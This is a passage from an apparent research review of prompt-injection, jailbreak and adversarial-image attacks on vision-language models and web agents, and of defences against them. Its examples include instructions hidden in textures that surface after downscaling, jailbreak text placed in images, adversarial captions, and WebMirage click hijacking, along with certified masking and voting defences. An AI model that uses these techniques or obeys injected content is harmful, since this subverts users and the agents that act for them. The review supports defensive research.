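A more recent attack gives a better reason to doubt that averaging is sufficient. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to build instructions into busy textures such as woven fabric, dense foliage and reptile scales. The letters are broad patterns of light and dark, so they do not depend on a few chosen pixels. The fine texture masks them at full size, but shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters.

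This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the large image already contained the message. Shrinking only makes the message easier for the model to read.

Zhao and colleagues tested 300 such images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe the image and any text in it, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then at a smaller size. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the instruction at full size and reported it after shrinking. The average success rate depended heavily on the smaller size:

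| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

Few products shrink images to 64 pixels. OpenAI's "low" setting, for example, allows up to 512. However, shrinking an image from 4,096 pixels to 512 is the same eightfold reduction as shrinking it from 512 to 64, and Zhao and colleagues did not test larger originals. The experiment also compares a model with itself at two image sizes, so it does not establish that people would miss the text.

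When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, a Gemini 3 Flash agent often noticed the hidden instruction but rarely obeyed it. The agent noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for the baseline, and took a harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33%.

Ordinary filters had almost no effect on this attack. In a separate test on 100 images, it succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and between 67% and 69% with area scaling, median smoothing, JPEG compression, blur or random masking. Most of these filters remove fine detail, but the attacker's message is in the coarse detail.

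ScaleGuard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, worked better. It compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After one round of retraining against the detector, the attack succeeded in 15.0% of 40 cases, compared with 42.5% without the detector. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests. But one round of retraining is a mild test of how well the attack can adapt, and examining ten versions of every image would use up much of the computing power that products save by shrinking images.

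### Whether low resolution protects a model

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies the resolution at which a current commercial model receives images and measures both how often attacks succeed and how much worse the model gets at reading small text or finding buttons. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover part of the question.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, varied the size of the attacker's letters. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on a white background, each 1,024 pixels square, and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. These are jailbreaks, because the user supplies the request. The table gives the share of requests that each model complied with:

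| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8-pixel letters | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10-pixel letters | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The models began to read the text reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels, and larger letters made little difference. By this measure, halving an image with 20-pixel letters would leave the attack working, while shrinking it to a quarter would probably stop much of it. Heavy blur similarly reduced Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Moderate blur barely changed Mistral's rate.

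An attacker who knows that images will be shrunk can write in larger letters. The small print on an invoice won't have been enlarged, so shrinking may make text the user needs unreadable while leaving the attacker's text legible. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how much useful text is lost this way.

A low success rate also doesn't prove that the model failed to read the text. GPT-4o complied with fewer than 8% of the requests even when the letters were large. A follow-up paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), separates two conditions for success: the model must be able to read the text, and it must not refuse. Lower resolution directly affects whether the model can read the text, but gives it no better reason to refuse.

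Lowering an image's resolution can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial noise. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) tested three models that find where to click on a screen to follow an instruction such as "open the settings". Attacks meant to cause any wrong click succeeded significantly more often at low resolution than at high, possibly because a small button covers fewer pixels in a smaller image, leaving the model less information to identify it despite the noise.

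*MissClick* (2026) measured both security and accuracy on the same kind of task, using compression and blur instead of shrinking. Either filter cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen spot to below 5%. JPEG compression also lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered screens from 84.20% to 79.25%, while another model lost less than one percentage point. The attacker did not know about the filters, so the attack success rates are a best case for the defence.

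The same caution applies to random resizing. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), random resizing and padding kept the success rate of an attack based on faint noise below 5% on two collections of photographs and below 10% on images containing text. But the adaptive attack of Athalye and colleagues had already defeated the same kind of filter on image classifiers.

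## Letting each classifier see only part of an image

An attacker who knows about a blur or a shrinking step can look for a change that survives it, because one model still receives the whole filtered image. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead describes a system that shows a classifier one narrow vertical band of the image at a time and returns the most common answer across the bands. A change in one part of the image can affect only the answers from bands that include that part. For many images, this limit is enough to prove that no attack of a stated kind can alter the result.

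The proof covers patch attacks, in which the attacker can choose one small region anywhere in the image and change its pixels in any way, but cannot change the rest. A sticker on a stop sign is the usual example. Levine and Feizi cite an attack in which a patch covering about 2% of the image reduced a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to zero. The leading defence without a proof kept only 14% accuracy when other researchers attacked it.

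### Counting the votes

In an image w pixels wide, a band s pixels wide can start at any column, wrapping round from the right edge to the left, so there are w bands. The classifier receives a special blank value in place of everything outside the band.

Now suppose the attacker places a patch m pixels wide, with its left edge at column i. The last band to touch the patch starts at the patch's right edge, column i + m − 1. The first starts at column i − s + 1, so that its final column just reaches the patch. The number of starting positions in that range is

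(i + m − 1) − (i − s + 1) + 1 = m + s − 1

Every other band contains the same pixels as before the attack, so its vote stays the same.

Each vote the attacker controls can reduce the winner's lead by two, because it can leave the winner and go to the runner-up. The winning label is therefore safe if its lead over every other label is greater than

2(m + s − 1)

If an image is 32 pixels wide, the bands are 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so a certificate requires a lead greater than 16. If "dog" beats "cat" by 25 votes to 5, the attacker can at worst make it 17 to 13, and "dog" still wins. If the vote is 22 to 8, the worst case is 14 to 16, so the rule gives no certificate. The attack might still fail in practice, since one patch would have to switch all eight votes to "cat" to produce that result. A lead of exactly 16 could become a tie. Levine and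 Feizi break ties by a fixed order of labels, so they can certify that case only if the winner comes before the runner-up in the order.

The count holds however the attacker designs the patch, even if the attacker knows the classifier, the band width and the voting rule. Researchers therefore don't need to search for a stronger attack the way Athalye and colleagues did with earlier filters.

Evaluations of these defences report ordinary accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and for which the proof holds. On CIFAR-10, with a 5-by-5-pixel patch, Levine and Feizi's defence reached 83.8% ordinary and 57.6% certified accuracy, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for the only earlier certified defence. On ImageNet, with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, it reached 44.6% and 13.9%.

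Certified accuracy depends heavily on the width of the band. In validation tests on handwritten digits, which are 28 pixels wide, it was 47.8% with one-pixel bands, 53.2% with two-pixel bands and 8.2% with nine-pixel bands. A one-pixel band shows very little of a digit. Nine-pixel bands give better individual answers, and ordinary accuracy rose to 98.8%, but a 5-pixel patch then touches 13 of the 28 bands, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 26 votes to be certified.

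### What a narrow view loses

Ordinary accuracy of 44.6% on ImageNet is well below the 76.1% reached by ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period. Voting combines evidence from separate bands, but it cannot recover evidence that depends on seeing two parts of the image together. On a speed-limit sign, for example, one band might show a 1 and another a 0, while no band shows whether the number is 10 or 100.

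*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how much of the image can influence each local feature that a classifier computes. This region is called the feature's receptive field. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224-pixel test images, so even a small patch can influence most features. In the paper's tests, a patch covering 3% of the image made the network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet pictures. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, such as 17 by 17 pixels, so a patch can affect only a few features.

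Ordinary networks then average the features, which lets a few extreme values decide the result. PatchGuard finds a cluster of features with unusually strong evidence for one label and removes it before adding up the rest. This removes strong evidence created by an attacker, while weaker evidence has little effect on the total. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, this method raised certified accuracy to 26.0%, with 54.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

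*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the band voting but improved the results by using a vision transformer as the classifier. This network splits an image into tiles and can relate any tile to any other, so it can skip the blank tiles and process only the visible ones. With bands 37 pixels wide, the largest version reached 73.2% ordinary and 38.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, it reached 90.8% and 67.6%.

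Skipping the blank tiles also saves time. Levine and Feizi's method took about 150 seconds to process 1,024 ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.67 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues cut this to 3.2 seconds by skipping blank tiles and using only every tenth band position. With these changes, ordinary accuracy was 68.3% and certified accuracy was 36.9%.

### Hiding a small area instead

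*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image and shows the classifier the rest. Each mask hides about 8% of a 224-pixel image, roughly the share that a 19-pixel band shows. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the system uses 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide. They overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

The system first classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it checks the minority answers in turn, keeping the mask that produced each one and adding every possible second mask, one at a time. It returns the first minority answer that stays the same with every second mask. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

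The proof's one condition is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, before an attacker adds a patch.

- At least one first-round mask covers the patch and gives the correct answer, so the first round can't agree on a wrong answer.
- When the system examines a wrong minority answer, at least one second mask covers the patch and gives the correct answer. This breaks the agreement, so the system discards the wrong answer.
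- If the correct answer is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch leaves only clean pixels visible. Every second mask then gives the same correct answer, and the system accepts it.
- If the correct answer is in the majority, the system returns it after discarding the wrong ones.

PatchCleanser loses little accuracy on ordinary pictures because the classifier sees most of each picture. The table compares the defences against a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture. The figures in the first row come from a later comparison and differ slightly from those Levine and Feizi reported.

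| Defence | What the classifier uses for each judgment | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | One narrow band | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | Small regions, with suspicious ones removed | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Salman and colleagues | One band, 37 pixels wide | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| PatchCleanser | All but one or two masked squares | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same vision transformer without a defence scored 84.8%. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser reached 98.7% ordinary accuracy and 89.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Its main drawback is that it took about 670 milliseconds per ImageNet image, while some earlier certified defences took under 15. With fewer masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

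### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures, with 84.5% ordinary and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

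The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote recovers the correct label. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masked copies, and only six are certain to hide the patch. Suppose the patch leaves one other copy with the correct label and gives the remaining 1,169 the same wrong label. The correct label has seven votes, so the rule for exactly six votes does not apply, and the majority rule returns the wrong label. A real patch might not have this effect, but a certificate has to rule it out. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues quote 82.4% and 64.9% for an earlier defence, MSGreedyCutout.

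*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in PatchCleanser and its successors. Their published certificates assume a clean image with a known label, but a system in use receives images that may already contain a patch. It can only check whether its answers for masked copies of the image agree with its answer for the unmasked image. If a patch has fooled the classifier, covering the patch changes the answer, so the check always fails. The system may still return the correct label, but it can't give the user a certificate.

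Band voting doesn't have this problem. If the winning label for a possibly patched image leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes, the clean original must have the same winning label, because the two images differ only within one patch. However, voting is less accurate. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a recent voting defence reached 71.4% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points less than the masking defences.

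MRCert uses up to four masks at once to certify images that already contain a patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE, a more efficient method related to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. But the extra masks make the condition for certification harder to meet. On clean images with a 32-pixel patch size, MRCert certified 39.5% and PatchCURE 53.4%, while both had ordinary accuracy of about 81%.

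Other researchers certify only that the system will detect a patch, which is easier than recovering the label. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% certified accuracy for Minority Reports, an earlier detector. But an attacker can trigger the alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

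### What the proof assumes about the patch

These certificates usually cover one patch, up to a maximum size that the defender chooses in advance. Size here means the share of the image that the patch fills, so a sticker that fills 2% of the frame fills about 8% when the camera is half as far away. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% for a patch of that larger size and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image, provided its masks are large enough. If the defender underestimates the patch's size, the guarantee no longer applies.

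How many images a defence can certify also depends on the shape and number of the patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Allowing any rectangle of the same area reduced this to 49.8%, because the masks also had to cover long, thin strips. Allowing two 1% squares reduced it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence they tested could certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

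The proof also doesn't cover faint noise spread over the whole image, because the noise reaches every band and no mask hides all of it. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, their defended classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

### Reading retrieved passages separately

The same approach works for text in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step finds several relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Normally the model reads them all together, so one malicious passage can affect how it treats the rest. A planted web page might state that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or contain a prompt injection.

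*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which each model call reads one passage, or a small group, and the system combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can insert one, pushing out the lowest-ranked. If the nine remaining original passages split 6 to 3, the answer is safe because the attacker can only make it 6 to 4, but if they split 5 to 4, the attacker can force a tie. The lead among the remaining passages has to exceed only the number of inserted passages, not twice that number, because the count already excludes the displaced passage.

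Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. In the main short-answer tests, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept when all ten calls respond. One malicious passage therefore can't introduce a new keyword, but it can add to the count of a keyword that another answer already contains. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords the attacker could cause to be kept, generate the answer for each set and take the worst.

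Another version combines the calls' outputs while the model is writing. At each step, every call gives probabilities for the next token, and the system adds them up for each token. No probability can exceed 1, so one malicious passage has limited influence on the totals. When the totals for the top two tokens are too close, the system can use the token that the model would choose without any passages.

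With one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. These tests used 100 questions from each collection and two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In actual attacks, prompt injection against Llama-2 on one collection succeeded 97% of the time without the defence and at most 12% with it.

The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on the task. On short questions about recent news, Mistral scored 69% with standard retrieval, 71% with keywords and 62% with combined probabilities. Using three passages per call removed that seven-point loss but weakened the guarantee, because one malicious passage could then corrupt a call that also contained two good ones. For short biographies, which draw on more of the material, quality scores fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2. RobustRAG took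 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as standard retrieval. It made ten calls per question, but each was much shorter than a single call containing every passage.

Questions that require several passages are harder to handle. If one passage names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, a call that reads only one of them isn't enough to determine where the company's founder was born. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. The guarantee also covers only the final answer, so if each call could send e-mail, a hijacked call could do harm before the system combined any answers.

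RobustRAG's guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are malicious, because the good passages no longer outnumber the bad. A defence against an attacker who can plant many pages therefore has to act earlier, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves it to the search step that selects the passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) still works on the passages after the search, but proves a limit on how far malicious passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. It mainly addresses false information rather than prompt injection.

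## Replacing images with written descriptions

Captioning describes an image in words and gives the answering model only those words. It discards far more than blurring or shrinking does. A photograph of a kitchen might become "a gas stove with a pan on the left burner". That caption leaves out any faint adversarial noise, but also the clock, the calendar and the label on the pan. A model still has to process the original picture to write the caption, so attackers can target the filter T as they would any other model.

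### Why images weakened early safety training

Developers built many early vision-language models by connecting an image encoder, which turns a picture into numerical features, to a language model that already refused harmful requests. They then trained the combined model on images paired with text. The resulting models still refused harmful requests made in text alone, but often failed to refuse when an image came with the request.

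Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, measured how attaching a picture affects a model's safety. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions, each with a harmless picture that the question doesn't need. With the picture attached, four of the five models they tested gave a harmless response only about 20% of the time. Without the picture, all five did so nearly every time. The words were the same in both cases, so adding the picture made the difference. Gou and colleagues suspect that image features shift the input away from the kind of text used in safety training, but their experiment doesn't test this.

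An attacker can also write the harmful request inside the picture and type only an innocent question, such as how to carry out the activity shown.

The same models were much better at recognising harm than at avoiding it. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, and asked each model to identify the unsafe ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, whether or not they saw the image.

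### How ECSO works

Gou and colleagues combined these two findings in a defence named ECSO, after the initials of the paper's title. It needs no further training and uses the same model at every step:

1. The model answers the user's question with the image in view, as usual.
2. The model reads the question and its own answer, and says whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user receives that answer and the process stops.
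3. If it says yes, the model describes the image. The prompt includes the user's question, so that the caption covers what the question asks about.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image. The prompt tells it to be harmless and ethical.

In one example, the picture contains the words "hack into someone's bank account". The model starts listing steps in its first answer, then judges that answer harmful. The caption then repeats the words from the picture, so the model receives the request as ordinary text and refuses.

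Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, where the typed questions are mostly innocent and the harmful content is in the image. They used eight of its 13 categories, leaving out those in which even text-only models did badly. The harmless rate is the share of responses that GPT-4, followed by a manual check, judged safe. The table shows the averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Where the harmful content appears | Harmless rate without ECSO | Harmless rate with ECSO |
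|---|---|---|
| In a generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| In text written in the image | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| In a picture with text added | 48.8% | 86.4% |

For the last two rows, Gou and colleagues report undefended averages of 31.7% and 32.1%, which do not match the figures for their eight categories. The averages here are calculated from those category figures and agree with their reported improvements of 42.2 and 37.6 percentage points.

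### How much the missing image contributes

ECSO makes the model review its answer, adds a safety instruction and removes the image. To measure the effect of that last change, Gou and colleagues tested a version that kept the image alongside the caption in the final step. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate was 91.8% without the image and 85.6% with it.

Removing the image therefore helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on removing it. ECSO raised the rate by roughly 71 points from about 20% without a defense, and about 65 of those points remained when the model could still see the image. Gou and colleagues report a larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, as one would expect when the harmful content is in the image.

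Another result suggests that the extra instruction matters. When Gou and colleagues presented the MM-SafetyBench requests as plain text, with no image and no defence, the harmless rate was 81.9%. ECSO achieved a higher rate on all three kinds of image. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the words "harmless" and "ethical" in the final prompt.

### What a caption loses

ECSO barely changed the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 64.6% to 64.2%. But ECSO captions an image only when the model judges its first answer harmful, and across five models and three benchmarks, the models wrongly did so on fewer than 5% of the questions. In every other case, the user received the answer the model had given with the image in view. The scores therefore don't measure what a system would lose by captioning every image.

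A rough calculation suggests that captioning could considerably reduce accuracy on the affected questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned 1.23% of the MMBench questions and lost 0.4 points. If the whole loss came from those questions, a net third or so of them went from right to wrong. The same calculation gives about a fifth for Qwen-VL-Chat and a tenth for ShareGPT4V-7B. The calculation uses small, rounded numbers, and questions that set off a false alarm aren't typical, so the estimate is only a reason not to treat the benchmark scores as proof that captions barely reduce accuracy.

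Including the question in the captioning prompt reduces the loss of accuracy. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the user asks about a picture of two elephants. A question-specific caption gives the elephants' positions, and the model answers correctly without the picture. The model answers incorrectly when given a generic caption that omits the positions. On MMBench, ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.5% with no defence, 66.1% with question-specific captions and 65.8% with generic ones.

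This remedy requires knowing the question before writing the caption. An agent comparing sofas on a shopping site may not learn until the fifth page that the shape of the legs matters, and the captions already written for the first four pages may not mention it.

ECSO also depends on the model's own judgment of harm, because a harmful answer that the model fails to flag in the second step goes straight to the user. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that ECSO did not improve safety on questions involving several images, and attributed this to the models' limited ability to assess their own responses in complicated cases.

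### ECSO on newer models

Later models have largely lost the weakness that ECSO was built to fix. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though none of the strongest models of late 2026. They report that simple attacks that put text in an image no longer work better than typed text. When they disguised harmful requests as set theory problems, the requests succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 54% of the time as typed text and 34% of the time inside an image. This agrees with the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which GPT-4o complied with typed requests far more often than with the same requests in images. For such models, converting an image into text may make compliance with a harmful request more likely.

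Zhang, Guan and colleagues also tried ECSO against encoded jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside something like a programming exercise. In one version, the model has to reassemble the request from a list of words and then fill in the missing steps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this attack succeeded 83% of the time both with and without ECSO. When the researchers attached an unrelated image to the same request, ECSO cut the success rate to 10%. With a blank white image, the rate was 14%. Without ECSO, attaching an image barely changed the success rate.

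A blank image contains nothing an attacker could use, so replacing it with a caption removes no threat. Zhang, Guan and colleagues suggest that the presence of an image simply triggers ECSO's later steps. If so, the protection came from making the model answer again under a safety instruction, which fits the earlier finding that most of ECSO's benefit on VLSafe remained when the model could still see the image.

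Attaching a meaningless image to every request is not a practical defence, because it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate for harmless requests from 3% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 78%. Attaching it only to requests that a detector flagged as encoded brought these rates back to normal. The detector caught nearly all of the programming attacks, but only 12% to 16% of those written as formal logic.

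An adaptive attacker can target the caption. In a test with 50 requests on GPT-4o-mini, Zhang, Guan and colleagues chose an image whose caption would describe the request as authorised. This raised the programming attack's success rate from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without the defence. They tried only two attacks on one model, and did not try putting the encoded request itself in the image.

Some newer defences use the caption in a separate check for attacks. In *DefenSee* (2025), a checking model receives the text found in the image and a description of the rest, and decides whether the request is an attack. To avoid refusing innocent users, the system also compares the request with small collections of malicious and harmless examples.

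### Turning text into images

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a defence that does the opposite of captioning by turning untrusted text into a picture of that text before the model receives it. A suspicious email, for instance, reaches the model as black letters on a white background, while the user's request and the developer's instructions remain ordinary text.

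The idea rests on models' tendency to follow typed instructions over instructions in images. The researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as replying in French and replying in German, with one typed and the other written in an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the typed one. They almost always followed an image's instruction when it was the only one, so they could read the images.

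Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trace this to training. Developers mainly use text to teach models to follow instructions, and they use images as things to describe or answer questions about. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions written in images, the success rate of attacks delivered as images rose by 13 to 19 points. The protection could therefore shrink as developers train models to work from screenshots.

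To test the defence against adaptive attackers, they pooled every attack found by two automated methods and by seven human experts who worked for 144 hours in total. They then tried each one on a set of banking tasks. They counted a task as successfully attacked if any attack in the pool worked on it.

| Model | Attack success with untrusted text as text | Attack success with untrusted text as an image |
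|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit was large for three models, small for the two that already resisted most attacks, and almost absent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In customer-service tasks, three models' completion rates fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points when every tool result arrived as an image. In programming tasks, one model's rate did not fall, while the other two models' rates fell by 9 and 10 points, because a single misread character can ruin a code edit.

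Turning text into a picture discards almost no information, so strictly speaking it does not narrow what the model perceives, but it helps explain when captioning is likely to do harm. As Zhang, Baroian and colleagues point out, refusing a harmful request and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours, and training on text strengthened both. Converting a picture to text can therefore help when a user has hidden a harmful request in it, because the model refuses more reliably in text, but it may also make the model more likely to obey a command that a stranger has hidden in a picture on a web page.

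### Attacking the captioner

Researchers knew years before ECSO that an attacker could choose what a captioning model wrote. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) altered photographs so that a captioning model described something else. Given an altered photograph of a stop sign beside a road, the model described a brown teddy bear on a bed, although a person would see no difference from the original.

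Their attack looks for a change δ to the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ)

The first term measures the size of the change, so minimizing it keeps the noise faint. The second term, the loss, measures how far the model is from writing the attacker's caption, and c sets the balance between them. At each position in the caption, the model scores every word in its vocabulary and normally writes the one with the highest score. The loss compares the score of the attacker's word with the highest score among the other words. Once the attacker's word leads by a set margin, the search stops working on that position and works on the others. With 1,000 photographs and randomly chosen target captions, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time.

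Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on web agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, classified advertisements and a discussion forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one image of their own, which takes up less than 5% of the page, by changing each colour value by at most 16 of 256 levels. The attacker might want the agent to put a particular product in the basket, or to report the wrong colour or price.

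Many agents in this environment receive a screenshot together with captions of the images on the page, because captions improve their performance. Wu and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on GPT-4o:

| Source of the captions | Method of attack | Captions carrying the attacker's message | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, freely available captioning model | Noise computed on that captioning model | 92% | 31% |
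| GPT-4o itself | Noise computed on other image models | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | Noise computed on other image models | – | 10% |

The drop from 31% to 10% does not measure the effect of captions alone, because the attacker had full access to the captioning model in the first version but not to GPT-4o in the others. The last two versions are a fairer comparison because both faced the same method of attack, which succeeded almost twice as often when GPT-4o captioned the images. One likely reason is that a captioner receives the altered image on its own, whereas an agent without captions receives it as a small part of a large screenshot. In a separate simulation, the attack worked better when the altered image filled more of the screenshot and worse when the page also contained text describing the original image.

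A hijacked caption reaches the agent as text. Wu and colleagues found that attackers who could only alter a picture succeeded 31% of the time through the captioning model, not far below the 40% success rate for attackers who wrote malicious text directly into a listing. The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time against the older model GPT-4V.

These results are compatible with ECSO's. In the MM-SafetyBench tests, the harmful content was visible and nobody had tried to mislead the captioner, so an accurate caption exposed it. In the web tests, the attacker designed the image to produce a false caption. ECSO also removes the image, while these web agents receive both the screenshot and the caption, so the caption gives the attacker a second way to influence them. Finally, ECSO would probably never have reached its captioning step in the web tests, because a model checking its own answer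 for harm would accept a statement like "The blue sofa is the cheapest", which may be false but isn't harmful.

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the captioner attack. Telling the agent to trust the screenshot over the text did not help, and rewording the untrusted text lowered the success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o looked at each image separately, wrote its own caption and overrode the original if the two disagreed, which reduced successful attacks to almost none. But most pages in the test had more than ten images, so the check needed many extra calls to the model. An attacker could also aim at GPT-4o's captions, 38% of which had carried the attacker's message in the earlier test. (Masking avoids this problem by covering an image with a placeholder, so no model has to describe it.)

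### Attacks that leave the caption alone

More recent attacks on web agents can work without changing a caption. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, point out that an agent can receive a false caption and still click on the right product. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the click the attacker wanted. By this measure, when they repeated Wu and colleagues' captioner attack in VisualWebArena with a different model, it succeeded only about 9% of the time.

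The WebMirage attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and in VisualWebArena. The attacker controls only one picture, such as a product photograph, and adds noise to it. While computing the noise, WebMirage rearranges the page many times, moving the picture and changing the products around it, so the result doesn't depend on one layout. It also analyses the agent's program code to find which words of the model's output determine the click. An agent may write a paragraph of reasoning, but its program might use only the words "click" and "item C". Targeting those words, rather than the whole response, raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

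Han and colleagues tested the caption consistency check against WebMirage, and the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The check flags captions that disagree with what the agent sees, but WebMirage can change which product the agent chooses without producing such a disagreement. Simple image filters helped more, but the attack still succeeded 82.5% of the time with blur and 75.2% with JPEG compression. Strong random noise reduced the success rate to 45.7%, but with that noise the agents completed only 58.5% of the tasks even when there was no attack.

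In VisualWebArena, the agents received captions as well as screenshots, and WebMirage succeeded about 96% of the time. Han and colleagues did not test an agent that received captions without images. Such an agent would not receive the altered pixels directly, but it would depend completely on its captioner, which an attacker could target instead.

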